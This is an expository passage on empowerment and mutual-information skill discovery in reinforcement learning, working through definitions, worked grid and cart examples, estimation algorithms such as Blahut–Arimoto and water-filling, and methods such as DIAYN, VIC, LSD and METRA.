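An ordinary reward is a fixed function r(s, a) of the state and action. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, express the resulting objective in terms of *state occupancy*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state. If d(s, a) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a, then, apart from a constant factor, its expected return is

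J = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

The agent can change the shares d but not the values r. In skill discovery, the agent changes both. Its reward for being in state s under skill label z is

log₂ p(z|s) − log₂ p(z)

where p(z|s) is the probability that the label is z, given that the agent is in s. Bayes's rule gives p(z|s) as p(z)d_z(s) / Σ p(k)d_k(s), with the sum running over all the skills k. The reward for one skill therefore depends on how much time every other skill spends in the same state.

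If two equally likely skills each spend a fifth of their time in cell 3, finding the cart there does not help identify the skill, and the reward is 0. If the second skill then reduces its share to a twentieth, p(z|s) for the first skill rises to 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and its reward in cell 3 becomes log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 bits. If the second skill stops visiting cell 3, the first skill's reward there rises to 1 bit. The reward changes even though the track and the first skill's behaviour stay the same. In practice, a discriminator estimates p(z|s), so the reward also changes as the discriminator learns.

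A mutual-information reward is harder to audit before training than a task reward, because in skill discovery the value of a cell is not defined until the skills exist. Once training has produced a deterministic skill, a designer can write a fixed reward that makes it optimal, such as 1 for every action the skill would take, but could not have written that reward without knowing the skill first.

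For some objectives, no fixed reward would work, even one chosen in hindsight. Zahavy and colleagues point out that every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, whereas an agent that must visit states as evenly as possible may have to act randomly. Their proof covers problems in which the agent minimizes a convex function of its occupancy, so it does not apply to skill discovery, which maximizes one.

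Empowerment does not shift in this way, because it is a maximum over action distributions and so does not depend on what the agent does. But *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that researchers have trained agents with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information under the agent's actual policy. If the cart with the faulty gear always commands "right" in cell 2, its effective empowerment there is 0, although its empowerment is 0.531 bits.

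A mutual-information objective can still depend on a task. Zahavy and colleagues show that skill discovery appears to share its objective function with generative adversarial imitation learning, a method for copying an expert. Suppose one label marks states visited by the agent and another marks states visited by the expert. Maximizing the mutual information between label and state would make the two behave differently, while minimizing it would make the agent visit the same states as the expert. Relabelling still leaves the mutual information unchanged, but the expert's behaviour now supplies a task. Whether such a reward is task-independent therefore depends on where both variables come from and whether the agent maximizes or minimizes their mutual information.

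### Preparedness as a hypothesis

This mathematics does not imply that a task-independent reward is useful. Salge and colleagues rely on a separate hypothesis that an agent which maximizes empowerment will behave in ways that help with a range of goals. They acknowledge that neither their chapter nor the wider work on empowerment is conclusive evidence for it. Klyubin and colleagues likewise call empowerment a "hypothetical candidate" for a principle behind the evolution of sensing and movement. They reason that animals can try only a small fraction of possible behaviours and that one wrong action may be fatal, so a signal that favours keeping options open could guide an animal where evolution has not yet supplied a more specific drive. This argument explains why such a signal would be valuable if it tracked survival, but it does not show that the signal tracks survival.

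Salge and colleagues also identify an exception: an agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek out the state its designer wants if that state has low empowerment. A charging dock at the end of a narrow corridor would be one such state. The hypothesis can therefore hold only on average over goals, and that average depends on which goals are likely. An agent that senses both its position and the lamp has more empowerment in the yard than at the workbench, but if nine out of ten of its future jobs involve switching the lamp, the workbench is the better place to wait. Even a guarantee for unspecified tasks would need some assumption about what those tasks might be.

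In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) cite a theoretical result that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average discounted reward, assuming rewards are uniformly distributed across states. They also report a strong correlation between empowerment and average task performance in language-model agents tested on text games, web browsing and tool use. When they increased the number of boxes obstructing a small grid from four to seven, and the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to five, average reward and effective empowerment (relative to its theoretical maximum) both fell.

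These results give the hypothesis limited support. In the text games, Song and colleagues drew the goals at random from the available states, which is close to what the theory assumes when it predicts a link. They also prompted the agents to pursue those goals during data collection. A competent agent should both complete more tasks and have more predictable effects on its surroundings, so some correlation would appear even if seeking empowerment did not help. The study used empowerment to evaluate agents, not to train them, so it cannot show whether an agent rewarded for empowerment would do better on later tasks.

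## Empowerment: information from actions to later observations

To steer an agent by empowerment, a designer needs an exact definition and a way to compute it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), gave the definition that most later work starts from. An agent in state s chooses a sequence of n actions in advance, carries it out without looking, and then reads its sensor once. If Sₙ is that reading, the agent's *n-step empowerment* is

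E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s), with the maximum taken over all probability distributions over action sequences

The cart's one-step empowerment is the channel capacity of its gear, which was 0.531 bits when one command in ten went wrong. Klyubin et al. stress that empowerment measures how much change the agent could make, which generally differs from how much it actually makes.

As with the cart's lamp, an effect the agent cannot sense does not count toward its empowerment. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, a companion paper from the same year, gives the example of a person who can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result.

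Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows its state. Suppose the cart's motor is wired correctly on half of all days and backwards on the rest. An agent that knows the wiring has 1 bit of empowerment every day, while one that doesn't has zero, because each command leads left or right equally often. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025) calls the averaged quantity general or context-free empowerment, and notes that an agent needs the context-dependent kind, E(s), to choose its actions, because it has to tell states apart.

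### A five-by-five grid

An agent on a grid of 25 cells can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was, and it senses which cell it is in. Since nothing is random, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

| Starting cell | Reachable in one step | Empowerment | Reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
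| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Diagonally next to a corner | 5 | 2.32 bits | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| Middle of an edge | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

Over one step, the nine cells that do not touch the wall tie for the highest score. Over two steps, the centre scores highest, and over eight steps, all the cells tie at log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits.

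The distribution that attains the maximum is not the agent's policy. If an agent at the centre chose evenly among the 25 two-step sequences, it would return to the centre five times in 25 but end two cells north only once, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. To attain 3.70 bits, the 13 reachable cells have to be equally likely, so "north, north" needs a probability of 1/13, and the five sequences that return to the centre share 1/13, or 1/65 each. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) derive the general rule for worlds without randomness, which is to weight each sequence by one over the number of sequences that end in the same state.

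The simplest way for an agent to use these scores is a greedy policy, which takes the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. With two-step scores, an agent that starts in a corner moves through cells from which it could reach 8, 11 and 12 cells, counting the one it is in, and arrives at the centre on its fourth move. It then stays there permanently, so its effective empowerment is zero in the cell where its empowerment is highest. When the effects of actions are uncertain, a greedy agent can average the empowerment of the possible next states. A designer can also use E(s) as the reward in a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the agent then maximizes total empowerment over time.

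Noise lowers these values. Suppose that one time in five a fault replaces the chosen action with one of the other four at random. At the centre, the outcome has 1.12 bits of uncertainty even when the chosen action is known, so one-step empowerment falls from 2.32 to 1.20 bits. In a corner it falls from 1.58 to 0.79 bits. If the fault occurs only at the centre, perhaps because the floor is slippery there, the corner has higher empowerment than the centre, even though the agent can reach fewer places from it.

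Empowerment over a few steps can also reflect the layout of a larger area. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and his co-authors found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a low average distance to every other cell, which made them good starting points when the destination was unknown. Salge and colleagues report similar findings in other simulated worlds but say that nobody has worked out when the relationship holds. It cannot hold everywhere, because the world may change completely just beyond the agent's horizon.

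### Computing the capacity exactly

Counting reachable cells works only when nothing is random. For noisy worlds, the standard method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts from any distribution over actions and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results stand out most. For the corner cell with the one-in-five fault, it works as follows:

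1. Give each of the five commands a probability of 0.2. Any starting values will do except zero, because the later steps only multiply them.
2. Work out how often each outcome occurs overall. Three of the commands (stay, and the two moves into the wall) normally leave the agent in the corner, so it stays there with probability 0.6 and reaches each neighbouring cell with probability 0.2.
3. For each command a, compute the divergence between the outcomes that follow it and the outcomes overall, d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a)/p(s′)]. This is 1.2 bits for each of the two moves away from the wall and 0.33 bits for each of the other three commands.
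4. Multiply each command's probability by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The two useful moves rise from 0.2 to 0.275 each, and the other three commands fall to 0.15.
5. Average the divergences, weighted by the probabilities, to get the current estimate of empowerment. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing by more than some small amount.

The estimate here starts at 0.68 bits and rises to 0.77 after one update and 0.79 after two, which equals the capacity to two decimal places.

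The algorithm becomes impractical on larger problems because it treats every action sequence as a separate input. With N actions, a horizon of K steps and S states, Mohamed and Rezende estimate that it needs computation on the order of NᴷS². Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and almost 9.8 million over ten. The number of states can grow even faster. An agent that observes a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible observations. The algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome under every sequence, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have.

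Pruning action sequences can extend empowerment to longer horizons. Salge and colleagues describe a method by Anthony and others that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends them from the states where they end, and prunes again. The method reduces the number of sequences but still requires a model of the environment.

### Learning a lower bound

Mohamed and Rezende avoid both the enumeration and the model by working backwards from outcomes to actions. If A is the action sequence and S′ the final state, then

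I(A; S′ | s) = H(A|s) − H(A|s, S′)

The last term depends on p(a|s, s′), the probability that the agent took sequence a, given where it started and finished. This probability is unknown, so they train a neural network, the *decoder*, to guess the sequence from the two states. Writing q(a|s, s′) for its guess gives a variational lower bound:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log₂ q(A|s, S′)]

Here E[…] is the average over the sequences tried and the states reached. The two sides differ by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, which is never negative. When the cart with the faulty gear lands in cell 3, the command was "right" with probability 0.9. A decoder that assigns "right" a probability of 0.9 gives the true value of 0.531 bits. One that assigns 0.8 gives 0.478 bits, and an overconfident one that assigns 0.99 gives 0.323 bits.

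Training alternates between two steps. First, the decoder learns from recorded triples of starting state, action sequence and final state. Then the distribution over sequences shifts towards those the decoder can recognize from their results, while another network learns to estimate empowerment directly from a state. Once trained, this network can score a new state without listing any sequences. However, a low score may mean either that the agent has little influence in that state or that the decoder has not yet learned to recognize sequences from their results.

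Mohamed and Rezende tested the bound by comparing it with exact empowerment values in rooms of at most 400 states, using images of 20 by 20 pixels and a horizon of five steps. Both methods found the highest empowerment in the same places, such as the middle of a single room. For two connected rooms, Mohamed and Rezende report a correlation of 1.00 between the estimated and exact values and an R² of 0.90. This is a good result because the location of the peaks matters more for choosing actions than the precise values do. However, the comparison was possible only in worlds small enough to compute empowerment exactly, where the approximation isn't needed.

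Mohamed and Rezende then used the method in larger simulated worlds with no task reward. In one, a locked door separates two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In another, lava spread through a maze, and contact with it reset the agent. By greedily choosing the action with the highest expected empowerment, the agent laid bricks across the entrance to a corridor and stopped the flow. In a third, the agent learned to roll away from a pursuing predator. They add that learning from pixels removes the need to choose a state representation by hand, but the designer still chooses what appears in the image.

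### Gaussian channels and the pendulum

For machines with continuous movements, many researchers approximate the environment with a simpler channel whose capacity they can calculate. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, summarize the method. One treats the actions as small pushes on a system that would otherwise follow its own course, and keeps only the part of the response that is proportional to the push. One then assumes that the pushes follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and adds Gaussian noise to the sensor, so that the capacity is finite. The result is

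y = Ta + z

where a is the action sequence, y the sensor reading, z the noise, and T a matrix that describes how strongly each push affects each part of the reading. T changes from state to state, and that is why some states score higher than others.

A standard matrix operation, singular value decomposition, splits this into separate channels that do not interfere with one another. Each has a gain gᵢ, the ratio by which it turns action power into signal power when the noise has a variance of 1. The empowerment is then

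E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the power given to channel i. The powers must add up to no more than a fixed total P, since an agent with unlimited power could overwhelm any noise. The best division comes from an algorithm called *water-filling*. It gives power to the strongest channel until a little more would achieve as much in the next strongest, then shares power between those two, and so on until none is left.

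The total power P can determine which state has higher empowerment. Suppose that state X has one channel with a gain of 4, and state Y has two with a gain of 2 each. With a total power of 1, empowerment is 1.16 bits in X and 1.00 in Y. With a total power of 4, it is 2.04 bits in X and 2.32 in Y. An agent that maximizes empowerment would therefore move to X when P is 1 and to Y when P is 4.

Salge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with a pendulum, the usual test case. A motor at the hinge can accelerate the pendulum, and at each step the controller tries five possible accelerations and picks the one that leads to the highest expected empowerment. In a typical run, the pendulum swings back and forth until it reaches the top, then balances there. The upright position scores highly because a small push, helped by gravity, can send the pendulum to many different states. Greedy control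 might have become stuck on the way up, but the pendulum's momentum carries it through states with lower empowerment. With a more powerful motor, a new ridge of high empowerment appears around the lowest position, and the pendulum hangs there in some settings and oscillates in others. The reward formula is the same in all these cases, and only the power limit and the length of the time step differ.

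The original Gaussian method requires known equations of motion. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019) removed this requirement by training neural networks to convert images and action sequences into a compressed form in which the final state is approximately a linear function of the actions. Water-filling then gives the capacity in the compressed space. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it, using this estimate as its only reward and pairs of consecutive images as its observations.

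Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, compared a later version of the Gaussian method with two variational methods, including that of Mohamed and Rezende. All three found the centre of a box in which a ball could roll freely, but only the Gaussian method consistently balanced the pendulum. The researchers describe variational estimates as often biased and unstable in training, and call their own estimator unbiased. But they compute the capacity of the channel that their networks have fitted, which can differ from that of the real system. Salge and colleagues point out the related weakness that a linear approximation blurs sudden gains in influence, such as when the agent comes within reach of a box it can push.

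The pendulum results show that these estimates are good enough to control a simple machine. They are weaker evidence that empowerment is useful in general, because the researchers already knew that the upright position has high empowerment. Zhao, Lu and colleagues attribute the success to a coincidence between the objectives of balancing and empowerment.

### Why empowerment is not an exploration method

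Salge and colleagues write that empowerment "is not designed to *explore* the environment", although an agent that maximizes it may look curious when it fetches a key or swings a pendulum to the top. Empowerment ranks states once the agent knows what its actions do near them. The agent on the five-by-five grid walks to the centre and stops, so it would never discover a hidden trapdoor in one corner. It can score highly while knowing little about the rest of the world. Curiosity-based rewards would favour moving on, which is why Salge and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

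Ignorance can even discourage the agent from exploring. If it has rarely visited a state, its model may give vague predictions of what each action does there, which the calculation treats as noise. The state then receives a low score and the agent avoids it, so the model never improves. Salge and colleagues list distinguishing truly random states from unfamiliar ones as an open problem. In practice, the agent needs another source of experience to learn its model or decoder, such as random actions or a separate exploration reward.

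The distribution that attains the capacity is a partial exception. In a world without randomness, it makes all the states within the agent's horizon equally likely, so Mohamed and Rezende call it an efficient exploration policy. An agent could act on it directly, but it would then be sampling states near its current one rather than maximizing empowerment, and it would have no reason to prefer states it had not seen before.

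### Feedback and groups of agents

Under the 2005 definition, the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. This makes the calculation easier but can miss influence that depends on reacting to events. Suppose wind carries the cart to yard A or yard B at random, whatever its first command. From A, "left" leads to the garage and "right" to the shed, while from B the directions are reversed. No sequence fixed in advance makes either building more likely, so two-step empowerment is zero. But a driver who sees which yard the cart is in after the first step can always reach whichever building she chooses.

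Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a *closed-loop* definition that includes such reactions. It relies on *directed information*, a quantity that Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback:

E(s) = max Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the steps t from 1 to T, and S₀ is the starting state s. The maximum is over all policies that may respond to what has happened so far. At each step, the formula adds the information that the actions up to that point give about the next state, given the states already visited. The cart in the wind now scores 1 bit, all of it from the second step. As before, the maximizing policy is used only to score the state, not to predict how the agent will behave.

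The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop one, and never higher than T times the logarithm of the number of actions. Part of the increase comes from observing the whole route instead of only its end. In a world without randomness, the closed-loop value is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable routes. From the centre of the five-by-five grid there are 25 two-step routes to 13 cells, so the score rises from 3.70 to 4.64 bits, although the agent cannot reach any new cells. Salge and colleagues had expected feedback to make little difference in most situations and to require much more computation. The cart in the wind shows that feedback sometimes matters a great deal, but the example is artificial, and how often such cases arise in practice is an empirical question.

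Other agents affect an agent's empowerment because they are part of the environment that responds to its actions. An earlier paper, *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, treated a neighbour's unpredictable movements as noise. Interacting with such a neighbour reduced an agent's empowerment, so agents that maximized empowerment avoided collisions without any reward for doing so.

Shah and colleagues extend the Gaussian method to several agents that each maximize their own empowerment. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own sensor and interference to the other agents' sensors. The algorithm applies water-filling to one agent at a time, holding the others' distributions fixed, and repeats this until it reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent could gain by changing its distribution alone.

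In the first setup, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to reach the upright position and hold the weaker one back. When the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could reach the top together, although each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would have. The reward had no term for competing or cooperating, and the outcome depended on the motors' relative strength.

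They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. When the agents did not maximize empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction, and average empowerment fell as the agents lost control over their own headings. When each agent steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

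Shah and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents kept open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible. Those agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. The two objectives are similar, but Shah and colleagues' agents sensed their own heading, while Charlesworth and Turner's saw their neighbours. Shah and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the choice of sensor matters. The models also differ in other ways, including how agents choose their actions, so the comparison does not isolate the sensor's effect.

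These simulations use known equations of motion, and each agent picks its next action as if the others would do nothing. Shah and colleagues leave training agents end to end on such a reward, or combining it with a task, to future work.

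## Skill discovery: information between a skill label and the states it reaches

An agent that maximizes empowerment seeks states where it could do many things, but it need not do any of them. Skill discovery trains the agent to do them. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a label z at random, then rewards the policy for reaching states from which z can be inferred. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, interpret this as maximizing the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills.

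Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) described an early version in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. Their skills, called options, are policies with a rule for stopping, and they measured the information between the option and the state where it stops. Unlike the fixed action sequences in the 2005 definition of empowerment, an option can react to what happens on the way, which matters a great deal in a noisy environment. In one test, the agent moved through a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, and the environment pushed it in a random direction after every step. Options of 25 steps that ignored the surroundings could reach the equivalent of 4.7 distinguishable states, compared with 45.9 for options that responded to them.

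### The objective and its lower bound

Let Z be the label and S a state that the agent visits under it. The mutual information between them is

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[ln p(z|s) − ln p(z)]

where E is the average over the labels drawn and the states that follow. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats. H(Z) is large when the agent uses many labels about equally often, and H(Z|S) is small when states reveal the label.

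Adding more skill labels does not by itself increase the information between labels and final states. Gregor and colleagues give the example of three options, the first of which always ends in one state while the other two always end in another, so the agent has only two distinct options. The information reaches its maximum of 1 bit (0.69 nats) when the agent picks the first option half the time, however it divides the other half between the remaining two.

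Because p(z|s) depends on how often every skill visits every state, skill-discovery methods replace it with the discriminator's guess, q(z|s):

I(S;Z) ≥ E[ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)]

As with the decoder that estimates empowerment, better guesses tighten the bound. The quantity in brackets is the reward for a single step.

Suppose there are ten equally likely labels. When the discriminator cannot tell them apart, it gives the true label a probability of 0.1 and the reward is 0. At a probability of 0.5 the reward is 1.61 nats, at 0.9 it is 2.20, and at 1 it reaches its maximum of 2.30. If the discriminator is confidently wrong and gives the true label a probability of 0.01, the reward is −2.30. Most of the possible reward therefore comes from making the skills distinguishable at all, and once the probability reaches 0.9, making them more distinct can add only about 0.1 nats per step.

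### The DIAYN training loop

Eysenbach and colleagues call their method DIAYN, after the title of their paper. It repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a label from a fixed, uniform distribution.
2. Run the policy with that label for one episode.
3. Give each state visited the reward ln q(z|s) − ln p(z).
4. Update the policy to earn more of this reward.
5. Update the discriminator to guess the label better from the states visited.

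The loop needs a chance difference between the labels to start. Suppose the cart is on its four-cell track with no dock, and the policy is given two labels, A and B. At first the policy behaves the same way under both labels, so q is 0.5 everywhere and every reward is 0. If, by chance, 60 per cent of the visits to the right half of the track happen under A, the discriminator learns this, and each step in the right half then earns ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 nats under A and −0.22 under B. The policy learns to go right more often under A and left more often under B, which makes the discriminator's next guesses more confident. Eventually the policy stays in the right half under A and the left half under B, and earns 0.69 nats per step.

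Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an even division of this kind is an optimum of the information term in a grid world. They also reward each skill for acting as randomly as it can. Their full objective is

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

where A is the action, and it simplifies to H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z). The subtracted term stops the agent from revealing its label through actions that change nothing, such as gripping a cup harder when the cup does not move. The randomness also pushes skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly close to another skill's territory will stray into it. In tests with a point moving around a box, the weight on randomness made a visible difference. With a small weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large areas unvisited. A larger weight spread them out, and a still larger one made them hard to tell apart.

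The term −ln p(z) matters in tasks where the agent can end the episode, even though it is constant when the labels are equally likely. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and the agent would do best by ending each episode as soon as possible.

### DIAYN's experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues trained DIAYN on three standard simulated robots: a half cheetah that runs in a vertical plane, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. The half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but no skill made it walk in a straight line.

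The researchers then scored every skill on the usual task reward, which the agents had never received. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, the low end of the 1,000 to 3,000 that standard algorithms reach when trained on that reward, but some of these skills merely stood for the whole episode. No ant skill scored above 1,000, which is close to what an ant scores by doing nothing, because the task includes a bonus for surviving.

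A learned skill can also serve as a starting point for learning a task. For each robot, the researchers took the skill with the highest task reward and continued training it on that reward. On average over five random seeds, all three robots learned faster this way than from scratch. The comparison leaves out the steps used to discover the skills, on the assumption that practice without a task reward need not be counted or that the same practice serves many tasks. Choosing the best skill also requires trying the skills on the task.

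### Why DIAYN fixes the distribution over labels

DIAYN differs from Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) in three respects. It adds the reward for random actions, its discriminator looks at every state instead of only the last, and it never changes how often it draws each label. Eysenbach and colleagues tested the last difference by running DIAYN with a learned label distribution and calling that version VIC. For a given discriminator, the distribution that maximizes the objective gives each label a probability proportional to

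exp(E[ln q(z|s)])

where the average is over the states that the skill visits. If the discriminator gives one label a probability of 0.9 in all its states and another label 0.3, the program will draw the first three times as often. The first skill then gets more practice, becomes easier to recognize and takes an even larger share.

Eysenbach and colleagues measured the effect with the *effective number of skills*, which is e raised to the entropy of the label distribution. Fifty equally likely labels count as 50 skills. When the program learned the distribution, the number fell about tenfold. They compare this to the "Matthew effect" in science, in which scientists who are already recognized attract more recognition.

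This is good evidence against learning the distribution in this way, but it doesn't test the whole original algorithm. Gregor and colleagues say that the distribution can also be fixed, and they fixed it in a grid-world experiment where the agent learned 30 equally likely options that ended in different places. However, *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) points out that a fixed distribution does not depend on the state, so it contains no information about which skills are worth using where, and the agent has no sound basis for sequencing skills.

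### The ant that poses

The main criticism of these methods is that small differences between skills can earn as much reward as large ones, because of the invariance of mutual information. When Park and colleagues gave DIAYN a continuous label with two coordinates, their ant learned to hold various postures in place. An ant trained with DADS, a 2020 method by Sharma and others, did the same. DADS predicts the next state from the current state and the label, whereas DIAYN predicts the label from the state. It rewards transitions that are likely under the current label but unlikely in general.

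With a continuous label, the reason is easy to see. If the discriminator's guess is a normal distribution with a variance of 1 around μ(s), the reward is

−½ |z − μ(s)|² + constant

The agent receives the maximum reward whenever μ(s) equals z. The discriminator could infer z from the ant's joint angles alone, in which case walking would not increase the reward. Walking might even reduce the reward, because it keeps changing those angles.

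Measurements are consistent with this explanation. Park and colleagues compared the first and last states of each episode and found that, on the half cheetah and the ant, skills learned by DIAYN and DADS changed the state less than a policy that acted at random. They also trained a controller to make the half cheetah jump hurdles by choosing among learned skills. The longer either method trained on the mutual-information reward, the less useful its skills became for this task.

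The postures contrast with the curved walks that Eysenbach and colleagues had reported. Their experiments used discrete labels, unlike those of Park and colleagues, and allowed episodes of up to 1,000 steps rather than 200. No experiment has separated the effects of these two differences, but the objective does not favor either outcome, so it is not surprising that details of the set-up decide which one an ant learns.

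### Showing the discriminator only the position

The usual fix is to show the discriminator only the ant's horizontal coordinates, x and y, so that posture cannot reveal the label. Eysenbach and colleagues did something similar in an experiment where the ant had to walk to five waypoints in order and earned a reward of 1 at each. Giving the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass improved the result, and they describe this as a way to add supervision.

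Like the choice of a sensor for empowerment, the restriction brings in task knowledge. The designer has to know which numbers in the state encode position and expect later tasks to involve moving to some location, though the restriction doesn't specify which one.

Even with this help, DIAYN performs poorly on goals outside the area where it trained. Park and colleagues tested this with a point that moves freely on a plane and must reach randomly placed goals without further training. The program picks the label that the discriminator associates with the goal. The position-only version reached all the goals when they lay within 10 units of the origin along each axis, but only 15 per cent when they lay within 80 units. For the wider range, the chosen labels were far from any that the policy had trained with.

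### Why unfamiliar states pay little

A second weakness is that the reward can discourage exploration. Gregor and colleagues noticed that an agent ought to seek out new states, since each might support a new option. But the discriminator has not been trained on a new state and will probably predict the wrong label there, so the reward is low and the agent learns not to return.

With ten labels, a skill that stays in familiar territory may earn 2.20 nats on every step. In a new room, the reward is 0 if the discriminator gives every label equal probability, and negative if it gives the correct label a probability below 1/10. If the agent came back many times, the discriminator would learn to recognize the skill's label there and the reward would rise to match that of the familiar territory, but the low initial reward discourages those visits.

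An agent can still learn to explore under this reward, even though the reward discourages it. Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a narrow hallway, where its skills had to overlap, and it learned to walk out into a large room, where its skills could reach different states. The agent maximizes total reward, so it will take unrewarding steps that lead to rewarding ones. But it must first visit the room often enough for the discriminator to learn to tell skills apart there, and random actions will do this only if the room is close.

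Gregor and colleagues responded by dropping the labels. In their second algorithm, one network chooses each action as usual, and another predicts that action given where the episode ended. The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities, summed over the episode. The predicting network can learn from any episode, including a random one, so its predictions become useful in new places sooner. In a four-room grid without noise, the information reached 6.0 nats, equivalent to 403 distinguishable end states. With three movable blocks in a 6-by-6 grid, it reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 end states. But *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that this reward is biased when the environment is random, and that the algorithm can then settle on a worse set of options.

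Other researchers kept the labels and rewarded the agent separately for exploring. EDL, by Campos and others, first trains the agent to spread its visits evenly over the state space, then assigns labels to the states it has found. APS, by Liu and Abbeel, adds a reward for states far from their nearest neighbours among the states already seen. Park and colleagues tested both methods and concluded that exploration bonuses are not enough to produce large, consistent movements.

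In *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023), five methods that reward only exploration failed to cover the floor, even with an ant whose state had just 29 dimensions. CIC, which combines mutual information with an exploration bonus, also left large areas unvisited. The likely reason is that an ant can reach new states without walking. *METRA* suggests that a robot rewarded for new states may keep discovering new combinations of joint angles forever. Like the skill objective, a novelty bonus does not favor a new place over a new pose.

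### Rewarding distance: LSD and METRA

Park and colleagues' own solution, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), is to reward distance. They start from VIC's objective with a continuous label, and let a network φ turn each state into a point in the same space as the labels. If Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) is the displacement between the first and last points of an episode, the objective splits into parts:

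−½ |z − Δ|² = Δ·z − ½ |Δ|² − ½ |z|²

The first part rewards moving in the direction of the label, and the second penalizes moving far. With a one-dimensional label of 1, a displacement of 1 gives a total of 0, and a displacement of 3 gives −2. LSD keeps only Δ·z, which gives 1 and 3 for the same displacements.

On its own this change would be useless, because φ could inflate its outputs while the robot stood still. LSD therefore requires that the points for two states never lie further apart than the states themselves:

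|φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ |x − y|

This is a *Lipschitz constraint*, which means the robot has to make a large change in its actual state to get a large displacement in φ. An ant trained this way walked far from its starting point in almost every direction, and went further than ants whose discriminators saw only position. With 16 separate labels, another ant learned five ways of walking, six rotations, three poses and two flips. In the test with the moving point, LSD still reached 92 per cent of the goals within 80 units, because its labels stand for directions, which remain valid outside the training area.

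LSD relies on the straight-line distance between states, which is a poor measure for camera images because a small turn of the camera changes almost every pixel. In METRA, Park, Rybkin and Levine replaced it with *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps in which the agent can get from one state to the other. They also replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the definition of mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the divergence, the Wasserstein distance grows when the states of different skills lie further apart.

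After several simplifications, the reward for a step from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, with |φ(s′) − φ(s)| ≤ 1 for every possible single step

As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel when the rewards in an episode are added without discounting, leaving only the total displacement along z. Suppose a robot needs 3 steps to change from one pose to another and 100 steps to cross a hall. The network can place the two poses at most 3 units apart, but the ends of the hall up to 100 units apart. Crossing the hall can therefore earn far more reward than changing pose, even though the designer hasn't specified which of the robot's inputs represent position.

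Temporal distance also restores part of the invariance that LSD gave up, because renaming the states or photographing them from another angle does not change how many steps separate them. Like mutual information, an ideal METRA objective therefore does not depend on how states are named, but it favors states that take a long time to reach. That bias may be wrong for a robot whose work consists of small, precise movements.

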